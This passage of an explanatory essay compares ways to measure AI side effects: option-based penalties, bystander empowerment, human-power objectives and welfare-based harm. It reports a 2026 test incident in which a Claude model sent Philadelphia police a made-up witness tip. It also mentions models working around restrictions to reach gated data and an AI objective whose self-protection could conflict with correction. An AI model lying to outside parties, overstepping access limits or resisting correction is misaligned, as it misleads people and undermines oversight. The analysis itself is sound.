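Unlike AUP, these checks don't use auxiliary goals. They preserve the ability to reverse whatever an action changed, even if nobody will ever want it reversed. They can also approve an action that hurts someone before it is undone. If an agent wrongly cancels a patient's hospital appointment and restores it an hour later, the booking system is as it was, but the patient may have spent that hour in fear. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that an action can do serious harm before anyone makes up for it, and they don't offer reversibility as a substitute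 for judging how severe the harm would be.

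## Whether the penalties match what people count as harm

The gridworld and SafeLife tests checked whether an agent avoided side effects that the test designers had picked in advance. They didn't check whether other people would have picked the same ones or ranked them in the same order, and few researchers have studied that question.

### What users put up with

For *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (2021), Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shannon Roberts and Shlomo Zilberstein surveyed 183 people about a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Participants would tolerate side effects that didn't threaten anyone's safety, though they wanted as few as possible. They were willing to help by giving the machine feedback or rearranging their surroundings, but would trust it less if it didn't improve.

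Participants therefore tolerated problems only if they didn't threaten safety. This doesn't tell us whether they care about options or welfare, because an accident that endangers someone's life or health threatens both. Tolerance also depends on how useful the machine is. Someone may keep a vacuum cleaner that scratches the skirting board because it saves her an hour a week, and still consider the scratches damage.

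A more useful test would use a few dozen mishaps, including painful ones that pass quickly and painless ones with permanent effects. Researchers would calculate the penalty for each mishap under AUP, relative reachability and a welfare-based measure, then ask people how much harm each one did. The best measure would rank the mishaps most nearly as people did.

There is some reason to expect the option-based measures to do badly on everyday mishaps. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) classify side effects by seven properties, listing severity separately from reversibility. They mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and self-driving cars that might splash pedestrians or frighten their own passengers by swerving. Such incidents can hurt, soak or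 scare people who can still do everything they want the next day. They suspect that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not to take the product out of use.

They also describe a method in which the agent learns penalties from people's feedback on its side effects, with larger penalties for more severe ones. The agent then reduces the total penalty as far as it can without doing its own task much worse. If a car's fastest route takes 20 minutes and the designer allows 10 percent slack, the car can take up to two extra minutes to slow down for puddles, but it won't take a detour that adds five minutes. The designer doesn't need a theory of harm, because the feedback can reflect pain, lost options or anything else people dislike. But feedback can be biased or late, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for dangerous side effects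 because it puts the task first.

It also matters who gives the feedback. The passenger gets to work sooner when the car doesn't slow down, and the pedestrian gets wet.

### A bystander's options

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures people's options instead of the robot's, particularly the options of people the AI isn't trying to help. In one example, an AI assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. The rest of the team find it harder and harder to meet, even though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them.

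Their measure compares the bystander's empowerment under two assistants:

disempowerment = empowerment with a reference assistant − empowerment with the trained assistant

The reference might be an assistant that acts at random. Empowerment here is the mutual information between what the bystander does and the state of the world a few steps later, or how much you would learn about that state by finding out what she did. Suppose she is at a crossroads and is equally likely to go in each of four directions, which lead to different places. Her empowerment is 2 bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four places. If the assistant leaves boxes in two of the paths, those moves leave her where she started, and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it boxes her in completely, her empowerment is 0. Yang and colleagues add up these values over a whole episode, giving later steps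 less weight.

Relative reachability can miss losses of this kind. If an assistant opens a door only when its user wants to go through, the bystander can still sometimes get into the next room, so the room remains reachable. But her actions no longer affect whether she gets there.

Yang and colleagues trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in gridworlds that also contained a bystander and movable boxes. Nothing in the training concerned the bystander. The assistants disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage.

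They also prove that the bystander must lose empowerment under certain conditions. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. For example, if the trained assistant makes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least half a bit, she loses at least 5 bits from them. If everything else the assistant does gives her back at most 3 bits, she must lose empowerment overall.

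These results show that helping one person can easily get in another's way, but the 96 percent figure is not a rate of harm, since it includes any fall in empowerment, however small. A random assistant is also an odd standard, because it may sometimes clear the bystander's path by luck, and hardly anyone would say that a helper harms her by failing to do the same. The people in these worlds are simulated and don't change their behaviour in response to the assistant.

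Yang and colleagues illustrate empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, and say that the one with a key has more empowerment even if it chooses to stay inside. But their formula uses the actions an agent is likely to take, so the key adds nothing if there is no chance that the agent will use it. By the same calculation, the man who was never going to visit his brother loses no empowerment when a clerk cancels his passport. An older version of empowerment uses the maximum over all the ways a person *could* act, so by that measure he does lose some. The two measures therefore disagree about the case that best separates options from welfare.

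### Everyone's possible goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) goes further than a penalty by proposing an AI system whose whole objective is to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The idea comes from Sen's work on capabilities. The AI doesn't try to find out what anyone wants, because people's goals change and are hard to identify. It only needs a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal.

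For each possible goal, the AI estimates the person's chance of reaching it, reduced if she would have to wait. It then combines these chances:

power = log₂ (sum of the squared chances)

Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The measure squares the chance of reaching each goal before adding, so reliability counts for more. Two certain goals add up to 2, which gives 1 bit, while four goals with a 50 percent chance each add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which gives 0 bits.

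Because the chances depend on how real people behave, options that overwhelm people add little to the measure. If a control panel has 1,000 unlabelled buttons that each do something different, a person who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting what she wants, and the squared chances add up to 0.001. With four clearly labelled buttons, they add up to 4. This accounts for confusion, but not for choices that are painful even when the options are clear, as they were to the parents who had to decide about their baby's life support.

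Heitzig and Potham also had to decide how to combine the power of different people. In a simple version of their formula, each person contributes 1 divided by the number of goals she can reach with certainty, and the AI tries to keep the total low. Suppose Ann can reach eight goals and Ben two. The total is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. Taking a goal from Ann raises it to about 0.643, but taking one from Ben raises it to 1.125, so Ben's loss counts far more. Some losses can't be offset by helping someone else. If Ann and Ben have two goals each, the total is 1. If the AI then takes one of Ben's, his share alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however many goals Ann gains.

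The measure matches a common view that it is worse to take something from a person who has little. But it treats all of one person's goals alike, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do with options. By this measure, a woman who doesn't want to travel loses exactly as much when her passport is taken as a keen traveller would. Using a list of fundamental capabilities might avoid this, but Heitzig and Potham chose not to, partly because such a list is hard to compile.

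The penalties don't capture the harm of pain well either. A goal can be any condition of the world, so being free of pain tonight is a possible goal, and a patient in agony can't reach it. But the penalties give this no more weight than his inability to be in the kitchen tonight.

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI with this objective to communicate well, follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes and respect social norms, without separate instructions to do so. They also expect it to protect "humans and itself" from harm and disempowerment. Protecting itself makes sense if people reach many of their goals with its help, but this can conflict with accepting correction, since people may want to correct an AI by replacing it. Under the formula, every extra goal a person can reach also adds to their power, so the AI would have a reason to keep renewing a woman's passport even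 if she has told it she never wants to leave home.

### Harm as lost utility

Other researchers have expressed the welfare account as formulas. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to her under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm is how much better off she would have been under the default, or zero if she would have been no better off.

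Only the shortfalls count, so benefits to some people don't cancel harm to others. Suppose one pill leaves nine patients in ten better off by 10 units and the tenth worse off by 40. The average gain is 9 − 4 = 5 units, and the expected harm is 0.1 × 40 = 4. A milder pill leaves everyone better off by 5 units. The average gain is the same, but the expected harm is zero, so an agent that subtracts harm from its reward will choose the milder pill.

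In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than some default level, when a better outcome was possible. Under their test of causation, Batman's heart attack counts as the cause of his death despite the cannonball. If Robin's default is a life without the golf clubs, Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them.

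Both welfare-based definitions need a number for how good each outcome is for a person, but neither specifies how to get that number. A designer who thinks freedom is good in itself can count it toward the number. These definitions measure something closer to what people care about than Turner's penalty does, but a designer has to know a great deal about people to use them.

### A painful hour or a jammed door

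Suppose a robot in a nursing home has to move a heavy cabinet past a sleeping resident and has only two ways to do it. It can squeeze past his bed and knock his bad hip, which will give him an hour of severe pain but no lasting injury. Or it can shove the cabinet through the other way and permanently jam the door to a roof terrace. The terrace is one of eight places in the building that the resident can reach, but he has never been out there and never will. Suppose also that the pain lowers his welfare by 10 units.

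| What the robot does | Power lost (Heitzig and Potham) | Welfare lost (Richens and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks his hip | 0 | 10 |
| Jams the terrace door | log₂ 8 − log₂ 7 = 0.19 bits | 0 |

The calculation counts only places as goals, and the man would have slept through that hour anyway, so hurting him doesn't reduce his calculated power. A robot that protects his power will therefore hurt him rather than jam a terrace door he doesn't use, while a robot that protects his welfare will jam the door. Yang's measure rates the two choices equally, because the man has no chance of using the terrace and the pain doesn't change where his actions lead.

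Most people would surely tell the robot to jam the door, but that answer could change if the terrace were also a way out in a fire. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will one day need it to escape, and that dying in the fire would be a loss of 10,000 units. His expected loss from the jammed door is then 10 units, the same as from the pain.

A robot that calculates welfare gets this right only if it accounts for fires and estimates their likelihood reasonably well. A robot that counts options is reluctant to jam the door whether or not it has considered fires. That reluctance seems foolish when the door is useless, but prudent when the door turns out to matter.

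### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, while the AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5, the model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. On a page about a murder, it found a tip form and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It also wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the website gave none.

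Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

Option-based measures would hardly register the tip. The model could do everything afterwards that it could do before, so AUP's penalty would be close to zero. The detectives, the victim's family and the people who live on that street didn't lose any options either. The welfare-based definitions do no better, because nobody's life went worse while the message sat in a spam folder. Some relatives may have been upset when they heard about it in October, but their distress can't be the whole objection, since the tip would then have been fine as long as nobody found out.

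Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility check might have stopped the model. The sender can't reliably take back a form once it has gone to an outside organisation, so the check would probably have required a person's approval. But it would have done the same for an honest tip from a real witness, because sending the message triggers the check whether or not the message is true.

The police objected strongly, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as they had heard nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October.

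Part of this is about risk. If the tip had got through, detectives might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. Both kinds of measure can include such risks, but the expected losses may be small. If there was a 2 percent chance that a detective would spend ten hours on the tip, the expected loss was 12 minutes, which people don't usually get angry about.

The rest of the objection is harder to express as a loss. The model lied about having witnessed something connected with a killing, and it used a service meant for real witnesses. The police had never agreed to take part in a test, and nobody told them about it for more than two months. These look like wrongs without harm, like the stranger's nap in Ripstein's example. Other incidents in Anthropic's report are similar. In some, Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The owners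 still had their data, but they hadn't agreed to give it away.

One police department's statement is weak evidence of what people in general count as harm, and the department has its own reasons to complain about a company that wasted its time. Still, the fact that the police could do just as much after the tip as before doesn't seem to answer their complaint.

Options matter more if there are many such tips. One false message in a spam folder changes nothing, but a thousand a day could bury the real ones, leaving witnesses without a reliable way to reach detectives through the website. A measure applied to one action at a time would register almost no harm from any of the thousand. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close its tests came to this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company's report doesn't give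 the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### Three uses for an option-based measure

If a designer treated lost options as the whole of harm, the nursing-home robot would choose to hurt a sleeping man. Counting "being free of pain" as a goal with a very large weight would produce better decisions, but the designer would have to set that weight by judging how bad pain is, and would then be relying on a theory of welfare.

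A more modest use of the measure is to set a firm rule against permanently taking away certain options, whatever the reward. The designer handles everything else in other ways. The rule only has to recognise large and permanent losses. It doesn't have to rank harms as people do, so it can work even though the measure can't compare an hour of pain with a useless terrace. It also protects people whose wishes the designer has misunderstood, and people who will want something different in ten years.

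The floor can't cover every option, because that would forbid a robot even ordinary actions such as frying an egg. Someone has to choose the options that matter most, and the obvious candidates are staying alive, keeping the use of one's body, moving about freely and being able to switch the robot off. Most of these are among Nussbaum's central capabilities or Feinberg's welfare interests. The affected person should usually be able to waive the rule, since a patient, for example, may want an irreversible operation.

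Slow losses are a greater danger. If an assistant books one more meeting room each week, no single booking crosses the threshold, but after a year the team has nowhere to meet. To detect this, the designer would have to compare the team's current options with those it had at the start, which brings back the problems of a starting-state baseline.

The third use is as one term among several. The agent's score might be

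reward for the task − *a* × options lost − *b* × suffering caused

where *a* and *b* are weights. In the nursing home, if each bit of power costs 10 points and each unit of suffering costs 1, knocking the man's hip costs 10 points and jamming the door costs 1.9. The robot jams the door, and if it could avoid both at little cost to its task, it would.

This comes closer to the range of things people object to, but nobody knows the right weights. The weights that Benjamin and colleagues estimated from their survey would be badly wrong for someone in agony. The kind of feedback that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe could supply better weights if it came from bystanders as well as users. The terms also overlap, so a careless designer would count some losses twice. For example, a broken leg takes away options, and part of the suffering it causes is frustration at not being able to walk.

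Consent makes more sense as a condition than as a third quantity to subtract. Before the agent does something to people or their property that they haven't agreed to, it has to ask. If consent were a quantity, a useful enough task would always justify going ahead without asking. Consent also changes what the other terms mean, since a patient who has agreed to surgery accepts both the pain and the scar. That rule and one against lying would have kept the false tip off the police website, and neither depends on how many options anyone stood to lose.
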